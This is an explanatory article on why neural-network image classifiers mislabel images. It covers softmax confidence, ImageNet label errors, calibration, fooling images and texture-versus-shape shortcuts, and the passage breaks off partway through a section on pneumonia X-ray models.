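# Why image classifiers mistake one thing for another, and whether validation and retraining can replace robustness

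## What an image classifier does and what counts as an error

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of categories, or classes. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers using labelled examples. People use classifiers to sort photographs, read medical scans and recognise what is on the road ahead of a car. A network may put an ordinary photograph of a cat in the class "fox" with a score close to certainty, and someone can often cause this error deliberately with a change to the image too small for a person to notice. Developers can respond by testing the network on more images (validation), training it further (retraining), or trying to build one whose labels do not change so easily (robustness). How far validation and retraining can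 replace robustness is an open practical question, and the answer depends partly on what counts as an error.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers that give the amounts of red, green and blue. The slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision, start with an image 32 pixels wide and 32 high, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), uses this format. Much of the research on classifier errors uses either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes, many of them breeds or species. For example, ImageNet has classes for Siamese and Persian cats but no general "cat" class. Networks commonly process ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each.

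A programmer can write explicit steps for sorting a list of numbers, but Batra says in *CS 4803 / 7643*, a deep learning course at Georgia Tech, that there is "no obvious way" to do so for recognising a cat. Moving the cat, dimming the lamp or putting a chair in front of the cat changes most of the pixel values but not the right answer. The program therefore multiplies the pixel values by weights found through training.

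Maji (2026) and Farhadi and Pratt (2025) explain the arithmetic with a four-pixel image whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. Each class has its own weight for each pixel, plus a constant. The score for "cat" is 0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8. Another set of weights gives "dog" a much higher score, 437.9, on the same four pixels. A classifier of this kind for CIFAR-10 needs 3,072 weights for each of the ten classes. A deep network stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between them, but it also ends with one raw score per class.

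Raw scores have no fixed scale. A function called softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 100%. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For a class k with raw score s_k, the share is e^(s_k) divided by the sum of e^(s_c) over all classes c. Suppose that a photograph of a cat goes into a classifier with three classes, and the raw scores come out as 4 for cat, 7 for fox and 2 for dog:

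| Class | Raw score | e to the power of the score | Share after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 54.6 | 4.7% |
| fox | 7 | 1,096.6 | 94.6% |
| dog | 2 | 7.4 | 0.6% |

The network labels the image "fox" with 94.6% confidence. A three-point lead over cat is enough to produce this confidence because each extra point multiplies a class's weight in the total by e, so fox's weight is e³, or about 20, times cat's. The formula doesn't guarantee that labels with 94.6% confidence are right 94.6% of the time, a property called calibration.

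### Training and the forced choice

Training needs a measure of how bad an output was, called the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the labelled class. For the cat photograph, that is −ln 0.047, or about 3.06. If cat had received the 94.6%, the loss would have been below 0.06. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) describes training as finding the weights that minimise the average loss over all the labelled images plus a regulariser, a term that typically discourages extreme weights.

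The training procedure uses calculus to find which way to adjust the weights. The slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is the confidence minus the target, where the target is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. In the example, the slopes are −0.953 for cat, +0.946 for fox and +0.006 for dog. To reduce the loss, the procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the cat score and lower the fox score by nearly as much, leaving the dog score almost unchanged. It then repeats this with the next images, going through the collection many times.

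Validation means testing the finished classifier, without changing its weights, on labelled images that were not used in its training, to judge whether it is fit for use. Retraining means training the classifier further, usually on new images or on images that it got wrong. Because this changes the weights, earlier validation results may not hold for the retrained classifier.

The network has no output for "none of these", and the softmax shares add up to 100% whatever the picture shows. A CIFAR-10 network shown a photograph of a real fox will therefore still pick one of its ten classes, though none is correct. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) explains that its confidence can be high because softmax measures how likely one known class is relative to the other known classes, so an unfamiliar object can score highly for whichever class it resembles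 most. In the running example, subtracting 10 from every raw score gives cat, fox and dog −6, −3 and −8 but leaves the confidences unchanged. Softmax can therefore give the same confidences to a picture that matches every class poorly as to one that matches every class well.

A developer can add a rule outside the classifier. One such rule, described in *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024), returns "unknown" whenever the highest confidence falls below a threshold. A threshold of 90% would still have let the fox label through. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) acknowledges that unfamiliar objects tend to get lower confidence, which is why thresholds help, but attributes their remaining failures to training that assumes the list of classes is complete. *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) instead gives each class its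 own independent yes-or-no output, so that all of them can be low at once.

### When the answer key is wrong

Counting a classifier's errors requires deciding what the right label is for each image, and ImageNet's official labels are not always reliable. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the original annotators judged whether a single proposed label was valid for an image, rather than choosing among all 1,000 classes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows the problems with this. "Quill" can look plausible until "feather boa" is offered as an alternative. A photograph of a desk gets one label although it also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse. Some classes are practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook".

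Beyer and colleagues used networks to propose candidate labels for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Where the networks and the official label did not all agree, five people judged each candidate. An answer counted as correct if it matched any of the labels kept for that image. By this standard, the official labels scored 90.0%, lower than two networks that scored slightly above 90.5%.

Photographs of desktop computers usually show a monitor and a keyboard too, so someone who picked at random among the correct labels would choose the official one about 30% of the time. Two leading networks chose it 71% of the time. They had learned patterns in how the images were labelled, which accounts for part of their measured accuracy.

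Estimates of how many labels are clearly wrong depend on how carefully people check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag 5,440 suspicious ImageNet labels and had five crowd workers check each one. For 2,916 images, 5.83% of the set, fewer than three workers backed the official label. About half of these (1,428) had a clear replacement. For 597, a majority saw both the official label and the algorithm's suggestion in the image, for 293 a majority saw neither, and for the other 598 there was no majority. CIFAR-10 had far fewer label errors, with 54 among 10,000 test images.

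These counts are minimums, because nobody reviewed the images that the algorithm didn't flag. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators review all 50,000 ImageNet images. The annotators judged about 12% of the official labels incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing on the list, and found more than one listed class in a third of the images. The higher estimate is more believable because the annotators checked every image, though they were not wildlife experts and some cases are hard for anybody. They changed one snake's official label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a near-identical species, and confirmed the change by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

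Classifiers still make errors after the labels are corrected. EVA-02, the strongest network that Volkov and colleagues tested, scored 91.33% on the old labels and 91.38% on the new ones. General-purpose models that handle both text and images gained more, with GPT-5.4 rising from 72.5% to 77.6%. Label noise mostly makes small differences in accuracy hard to interpret, because a one-point lead on ImageNet may reflect better vision or a better fit to the quirks of the labels.

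### Near misses and gross errors

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one strong network made on 20,000 ImageNet images. A panel of five threw out 298 of them because the network's label was acceptable, the case was unclear or the official label was wrong. The title comes from a picture of an unbaked bagel with the official label "dough", which the network had reasonably labelled "bagel".

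That left 378 real mistakes. The panel attributed 64% of them to confusion between similar classes, such as the kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees, two breeds of large white dog. Another 14% occurred because the network had to choose from a fixed list that lacked the right label, as when it called a chinchilla a "hamster". In a further 14%, the network seems to have relied mostly on the surroundings, as when it labelled a desk scene "desktop computer" though no such computer was visible. The rest involved unusual examples of a class, such as an odd-looking stove. The panel also rated about 40% of the mistakes "major", meaning that a person who knew the class definitions would find them obviously wrong, as with dough labelled as a jigsaw puzzle.

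Human judgement is also weakest on breeds and species. On a subset of 1,000 images, the best human labeller scored 95.4% on animals and other organisms, compared with 97.4% for the network. On objects, the human scored 99.0% and the network 98.1%. A disagreement over a dog's breed is therefore weak evidence that a network is bad at recognising images.

Accuracy ignores all these distinctions. It is the share of images whose predicted label matches the answer key, and every error lowers it by the same amount, whether the network mistakes a Siamese cat for a Persian or for a truck. Cross-entropy ignores them too. In the running example, the loss is 3.06 because cat received 4.7%, and it would still be 3.06 if the other class had been "truck" instead of "fox". Standard training gives the network no information about which wrong answers are closer to the right one.

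Researchers have tried to measure the severity of mistakes with WordNet, the hierarchy of nouns from which ImageNet takes its classes. Bertinetto and colleagues score a mistake by the height of the lowest category that contains both the correct class and the predicted one. That category is low in the hierarchy for two breeds of cat, higher for a cat and a fox, which are both carnivores, and near the top for a cat and a truck. They found that mistakes had become much rarer over several generations of networks, but the mix of mild and severe ones had hardly changed.

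The average severity of mistakes is easy to misread, though. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) reports that some networks trained to make milder mistakes had only added more mild ones, which lowers the average without removing any severe ones. Distance in a hierarchy of nouns also differs from harm. Bertinetto and colleagues point out that it is better for a self-driving car to mistake a lamppost for a tree than a person for a tree. WordNet treats the lamppost mistake as the more severe one, because people and trees are both organisms and a lamppost is an artefact. Measuring severity as danger requires specifying how harmful each mistake would be in the particular use.

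### Three properties that come apart

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. It measures performance on images like those in the test, but not on images that have changed. Images can change naturally, through different cameras, lighting, backgrounds or viewpoints, or deliberately, when someone searches for an alteration that makes a particular network fail. A network can do well on any one kind of image, whether unaltered, naturally changed or deliberately altered, and badly on the others.

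Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use two imaginary networks to distinguish stability from accuracy. One falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on new photographs, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second classifies the new photographs more accurately, but the first is more stable. Taori and colleagues therefore ask whether a network does better on new photographs than its standard accuracy would predict. Among 204 real ImageNet networks, they found that stability under artificial alterations, including those designed to cause errors, often brought little or no stability under natural changes.

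Even networks trained to resist deliberate changes to an image are much less accurate under attack than on clean images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list one such network, Swin-L, at 79.7% on clean ImageNet images and 62.3% when an attack may shift every pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range. Ordinary networks can do better on clean images, so someone choosing by clean accuracy alone will pick a different network from someone who expects an attacker. The best clean accuracy that Bunzel (2026) records for an ordinary network in *VanillaBench* is 91.0% on ImageNet and 99.5% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network that best resists attack reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.3% under attack.

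The relationship between the two kinds of stability is less settled. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 networks and found that training against attacks lowered accuracy on most of their collections of naturally or artificially shifted images. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 networks and found that such training improved robustness to images from other domains but lowered accuracy on clean images. The disagreement is probably partly due to how robustness was measured. Hesse and colleagues divide each result by the network's clean accuracy, so a network with lower clean accuracy scores better if it loses a smaller share of it, and their images from other domains are mostly sketches, outlines and stylised pictures.

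A classifier can also be stable without having sound categories. One that labelled every image "cat" would be perfectly stable. Robust accuracy rules out that case because it counts only images whose label is correct and stays correct under small changes, but it covers only images close to existing photographs. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of attack-resistant networks disagreed sharply, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 85% of the time or slightly more. The networks that the images targeted predicted it about half the time, no better than chance. Seventeen other attack-resistant networks, which were not used to make the images, agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

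## Why a wrong label can come with high confidence

Softmax only compares the listed classes with each other, so the 94.6% confidence in "fox" from the running example depends on the gaps between the raw scores, not on how familiar the photograph is. Doubling the three scores from 4, 7 and 2 to 8, 14 and 4 raises that confidence to about 99.75%, even though the photograph is the same.

### Why training keeps raising the scores

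Suppose the photograph does show a fox. The loss is then −ln 0.946, or about 0.055. Doubling the scores cuts it to 0.0025, although the label was already right. The slope of the loss with respect to the fox score (the confidence minus 1) moves toward zero as confidence grows but never reaches it. Each additional training pass over the image therefore pushes the scores a little further apart.

Errors work against this, since doubling the scores on the cat photograph raises the loss from 3.06 to 6.0. Suppose "fox" is the right label for 80% of a group of similar images. The average loss on that group is about 0.50 if the network gives fox 80% confidence and 0.93 if it gives fox 99%, so the loss is lower when confidence matches accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) points out that with unlimited data, perfectly calibrated confidences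 would give the lowest loss. But real training collections are finite, and a large network can learn to label nearly every image in them correctly. Confidence close to 100% then gives the lowest loss on those images, and that confidence carries over to new images, on which the network is right less often.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Late in training, the network's confidences became less accurate even as it classified more test images correctly. Its loss on those images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Calibration also got worse with more layers, wider layers and a weaker penalty on large weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these caused the problem.

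### Measuring calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, the share of correct labels among those with confidence p is exactly p. No finite test can check every level separately, so researchers sort the test images into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of images in each bin:

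ECE = sum over bins of (images in bin ÷ all images) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For example, 1,000 images might be split into two bins. The first has 600 images with an average confidence of 95%, and the network is right on 90% of them, a gap of 5 points. The second has 400 images with an average confidence of 70%, and the network is right on 72% of them, a gap of 2 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 percentage points. The first bin's overconfidence and the second bin's underconfidence both add to the total.

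The number of bins can change the ECE enough to reverse a conclusion. With many bins, each holds few images, and chance differences between accuracy and confidence inflate the ECE. Minderer and colleagues found that, within one family of networks, the more accurate ones looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

A perfectly calibrated classifier still makes mistakes. Among 10,000 images that it labels with 99% confidence, about 100 labels are wrong, and the confidence can't be used to find them because it is the same for all 10,000. The errors can also be concentrated in one kind of image. The classifier could be right on all of 9,500 easy images but on only 80% of 500 photographs of cats that look like foxes. That also makes 100 errors in 10,000, so the classifier is calibrated on the whole set but badly overconfident about those cats. A classifier that gave every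 label 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence would be useless for finding mistakes.

### From overconfidence to a mixed picture

The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one number, the temperature, before softmax. A temperature of 2 turns the example's scores into 2, 3.5 and 1 and lowers the confidence in "fox" to 76.6%. The label is still "fox", because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on labelled images kept out of training. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling did better than more elaborate methods on most of their image collections.

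Their finding that modern networks are overconfident is now partly out of date. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 networks from 16 families and found that several newer designs, notably the Vision Transformer (ViT), were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. Neither size nor the amount of training data explained the difference. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that three still newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than the ViT in the same comparison (86.2% against 81.8%) but had more than twice the calibration error.

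| Source | Network and images | Typical fault | ECE (points) | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | overconfident | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-152, ImageNet | overconfident | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Hekler and colleagues | ViT, ImageNet | overconfident | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Hekler and colleagues | ConvNeXt, ImageNet | underconfident | 9.4 | 1.6 |

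Networks can still be overconfident. The ten-class network in *ShiftGuard* (2026) had an average confidence of 98.1% but an accuracy of 92.4% on the same 1,000 images. Results on ImageNet also don't carry over reliably to other subjects. When Hekler and colleagues adapted networks to four kinds of medical image, convolutional networks (which slide small filters across the image) were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

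CLIP, the best-known vision-language model, learned to match pictures with captions, so a user can turn it into a classifier by supplying the class names as text, without training it on labelled examples. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.1 points on ImageNet for a model used this way, and an average of 4.4 over 11 collections. Tuning the text prompt on labelled images of some classes raised the average to 12.5 points on classes left out of the tuning. For types of aircraft, the ECE rose from 6.6 to 30.4 points and accuracy fell from 35.9% to 24.8%.

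How such a model was trained also affects how well its confidence can be corrected. *Language as a Label* (2025) reports that scaling by a single temperature brings the confidence of CLIP-style models close to their accuracy but works less well for SigLIP. SigLIP's training scores each image-text pair separately, so it never compares the classes with one another. Less is known about chat models that answer questions about pictures and state their confidence in words. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) cites several studies that found them overconfident, but notes a lack of systematic evaluation.

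### Why confidence can approach 100% far from the data

So far, this section has covered images similar to the training images. A stronger result holds for unfamiliar inputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) gave a short proof that, for a very common kind of network, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move far enough from the training data in almost any direction.

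1. The non-linear step in these networks is the ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For any given input, each ReLU is therefore either on or off.
2. As long as no ReLU switches, the whole network collapses into one weighted sum of the pixels per class, plus a constant. The space of possible inputs thus divides into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the pixels.
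3. Now multiply all the pixel values of an input x by a growing number α, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex (they have no dents), so a line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must end up in one of them and stay there.
4. In that last region, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k holds the class's pixel weights, v_k · x is the weighted sum for the original input, and a_k is the constant. The gap between the leading class and any other grows in proportion to α.
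5. Softmax depends only on these gaps. As they grow without limit, the leading class's share approaches 100%.

Doubling the scores for cat, fox and dog is a small example of this. If the constants in the last region were zero and the weighted sums were 4, 7 and 2, then α = 2 would give the 99.75% from before and α = 3 would give 99.99%. The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in the last region, which is nearly always true after ordinary training. The word "almost" allows for the rare directions in which two classes tie for the highest weighted sum. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem, because if the scores are divided by 2, an input about twice as far out still gets the same confidence.

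Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't go arbitrarily far in any direction. To test images within those limits, they first scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network gave it 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then forced the pixel values back into the valid range, and 99.9% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence. The network's average confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% even on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes.

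Not every classifier behaves this way. In a radial basis function network, the scores depend on the distance to stored training examples and fall to zero far from all of them, so softmax gives every class about the same share. Hein and colleagues trained ReLU networks to give all classes equal shares on noise images, which were altered at each step to raise the confidence. Average confidence fell from 100% to 11% on such altered noise and from 80% to 26% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it stayed at 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100. The training lowered confidence on noise and on images unlike the training photographs, but not on unfamiliar objects in similar photographs, which are the more likely problem in use.

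Later work changes the output instead. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that provably scores higher than the original ones far from the training data. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, leave the trained network as it is and blend its output with a fallback, giving the fallback more weight as an input gets further from the training data. They stress that this distance can show when to distrust the network but not what the right answer is, so the user has to choose the fallback.

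### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that it is easy to make meaningless images that a network labels with high confidence, even with every pixel value in the valid range. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps each change that raises the network's confidence in some class. Starting from random noise, the algorithm needed fewer than 50 rounds to produce images that a network for handwritten digits labelled with at least 99.99% confidence, though no person would see a digit in them.

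High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. Changing pixels independently gave a median confidence of only 21.6% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. A second method generated regular patterns with symmetry and repetition, and its median reached 88.1% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs. Some of these patterns make sense once you know the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. The algorithm needed to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the others, not a whole object.

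Nguyen and colleagues attribute the result to how classifiers divide the space of possible images. Training sets boundaries between classes, and the region on the "starfish" side of every boundary is far larger than the part containing starfish photographs. An image deep inside that region can get a very high starfish score without looking like anything recognizable. AlexNet, the ImageNet network in this experiment, is obsolete. But in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still find noise images in the huge region that a network classifies as "cat" with high confidence.

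Retraining the networks with the fooling images as an extra class had mixed results. The digit network was as easy to fool after 15 rounds as before. The ImageNet network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7% after one round. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. If so, the ImageNet network learned to spot one style of artificial image rather than unfamiliar images in general.

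### When the images change

A network's calibration depends on the images used to measure it. If the camera, the weather or the hospital changes, the share of correct labels can fall while the confidence scores stay high, and a temperature chosen on the old images does not reflect the new ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of methods under such distribution shift. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), it found that calibration got worse even where accuracy partly held.

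*Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models and Their Sensitivity to Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a satellite-image classifier had an expected calibration error of 40.0 points under heavy simulated cloud. After temperature scaling fitted on clear images, the error was 40.3. One proposed cause, from *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), is that networks rely for their sharpest judgements on fine texture, which is what blur, noise and a new camera change most.

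Recalibration can even do harm. Hekler and colleagues found that on artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures, temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, one of the underconfident networks, by 1.8 points at severity level 4 and 3.4 points at level 5, the most severe. Temperature scaling corrects an underconfident network by raising its confidence to suit clean images. Corruption lowers accuracy faster than confidence, so the added confidence increases the resulting error. Without recalibration, the ECE of these newer networks was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower on a fresh set of ImageNet-style photographs than on familiar images, while that of older networks was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher. But part of the newer networks' improvement comes from their underconfidence offsetting the faster drop in accuracy, which can't be relied on. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the same designs to photographs of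 skin lesions and corrupted those, calibration error again rose with the error rate.

The broadest recent evidence is more encouraging about large-scale training. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a different scanner, country or method of staining tissue. Networks adapted from large general-purpose ones were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Averaging the outputs of several networks also improved calibration. For single networks, the best method was to add a few unrelated images to the set used for recalibration, so that the correction also accounted for unfamiliar input. Methods that improved calibration on shifted images often worsened it on familiar ones, so a developer has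 to guess how much the images will change.

### What confidence is still good for

A defender of softmax confidence can reply that most uses don't need an exact probability, only lower confidence for wrong labels than for right ones, so that someone can check the doubtful cases first. The standard measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence values would score about 50%. The network in *ShiftGuard* scored 92.3%, so its confidence separated errors from correct labels quite well even though it was several points too high on average. Minderer and colleagues likewise found that when they withheld the networks' least confident labels at a fixed penalty, the more accurate network usually beat the better calibrated one.

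This reply holds best for accurate networks on familiar images. CLIP was right only 35.8% of the time on satellite pictures from the EuroSAT collection, and *ViLU* (2025) reports that two scores derived from its confidence separated errors from correct labels with only 64.1% and 74.3% success. Confidence was least useful where the network made the most errors. Someone without labelled images from the new setting can't easily tell that confidence has become less useful there.

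Even a good ranking leaves some errors near the top. At 92.3%, about one comparison in 13 puts a wrong label above a right one. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, trace part of the problem to the information softmax discards. The second-to-last layer of a common ViT describes each image with 768 numbers. Around any given image, these numbers can change slightly in 768 independent directions, 767 of which leave the confidence practically unchanged. An image can therefore be very unlike the training examples of its predicted class and still get the same confidence as a typical one.

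Most measures of an image's distance from the training images repeat information already in the classifier's confidence. In *ShiftGuard*, adding the distance from the centre of the predicted class lowered the AUROC from 92.3% to 88.1%. Shin and Kim first removed the directions that best separate the classes, then measured the distance to training images of the predicted class. Combining this distance with confidence matched or improved the ranking of errors in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images. The gains were small where confidence already ranked errors well, and largest on unusual photographs and on drawings and other renditions of familiar objects.

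## Why ordinary photographs are put in the wrong category

The gaps between raw scores explain how a cat can get the label "fox" with 94.6% confidence, but not why fox scored highest. This can happen even if nobody has tampered with the photograph. During training, the network may have learned to raise the fox score for features that usually appeared with foxes, such as reddish fur or a background of trees, and this photograph of a cat contains one of them.

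### Features that predict the label

The loss depends only on the network's confidences and the labels, so using any feature that helps predict the labels lowers it, even if the feature has nothing to do with being a fox. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training images but does not define the category.

Suppose a training collection has equal numbers of fox and cat photographs, with 95% of the fox photographs showing woodland and 95% of the cat photographs showing a room. A network could ignore the animal and give 95% confidence to the class that usually appears in those surroundings. Its average loss would be 0.20, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Three quarters of that loss comes from the few photographs that break the pattern, so further training may teach the network about the animal, but a large network may memorise the exceptions instead. Test photographs from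 the same source have the same pattern, so a network that relies on the surroundings would score highly on them too.

### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested one possible shortcut by combining the shape of one thing with the texture of another. They took 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. They used only pictures that all four networks in the study labelled correctly. They then used a style-transfer algorithm to repaint the objects with the textures, producing 1,280 images.

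In the best-known example, elephant skin fills the outline of a cat. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, gave the original cat photograph 71.1% for "tabby cat" and 17.3% for "grey fox". It gave the altered image 63.9% for "Indian elephant", and none of its top three labels was a kind of cat.

People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and picked one of the 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues excluded answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Among the remaining answers, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

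Classifiers prefer texture partly because ImageNet doesn't require much attention to shape. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network restricted to 9-by-9-pixel patches had the official label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the images, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. When they trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its share of shape choices rose to 81%. The training images therefore contributed greatly to the preference for texture.

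Larger models have closed much of the gap. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports that a very large Vision Transformer chose shape over texture 87% of the time. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found that most chat models that accept pictures chose shape more often than texture, though less often than people did. Rewording the question moved one model's share of shape choices between 49% and 72% with little effect on its accuracy, so the model had information about both shape and texture.

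| Who or what chose | Share of shape choices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | about 60% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| Chat models, multiple choice | 52.9% to 73.8% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| ViT-22B | 87% | Djolonga and colleagues |

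The improvement does not extend to every new network. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks trained on a small version of ImageNet still rely mostly on texture, and that adding language to the training makes them rely more on shape.

These percentages may not measure what they seem to. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that recognises the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. When networks could answer with any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they recognised the shape in only 4% of the repainted images and the texture in 21%. People also often disagreed about the textures. With clearer pictures of separate shapes and textures, ResNet-50 had almost no preference for either, and the more accurate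 networks were generally better at using both.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the repainting also covered the background, so texture took up more of the image than shape did. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away fine texture. It kept 83% when they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid, where people kept 76%. Shuffling leaves texture intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have done well.

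Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 depends on local shape, meaning the contours of small parts such as an ear or a wheel. A modern training recipe raised the same network's figure from 28% to 62%. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet, which could account for some of the damage. But both experiments fit the more modest claim that older networks could label most photographs from small details and made little use of the whole outline.

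### Cows on beaches

An object's surroundings can mislead a network even when it recognises the object's parts well. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery and colleagues, 2018) gives examples in which a recognition system labelled cows correctly on alpine pastures but missed them or labelled them poorly on beaches. For one beach photograph, the system's top answers included "mammal", "water" and "beach", each with at least 94% confidence, but not "cow".

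A few striking photographs can't show how common the problem is, so Beery and colleagues assembled a collection from 20 camera traps, which take a picture when triggered by heat or movement. Each camera stays in one place, so the background hardly changes between images. A network can learn to associate a particular bush or slope with the species that usually walks past it. Testing the network on pictures from a new camera reveals how much it relied on the location. Beery and colleagues found that recognition generalized poorly to new locations. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the collection's images from the American Southwest with others from the African savanna to study the effect of moving a classifier between regions.

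### The pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital

Some shortcuts, unlike a beach behind a cow, are invisible to anyone who isn't looking for them. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Mount Sinai had many inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and its labels also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

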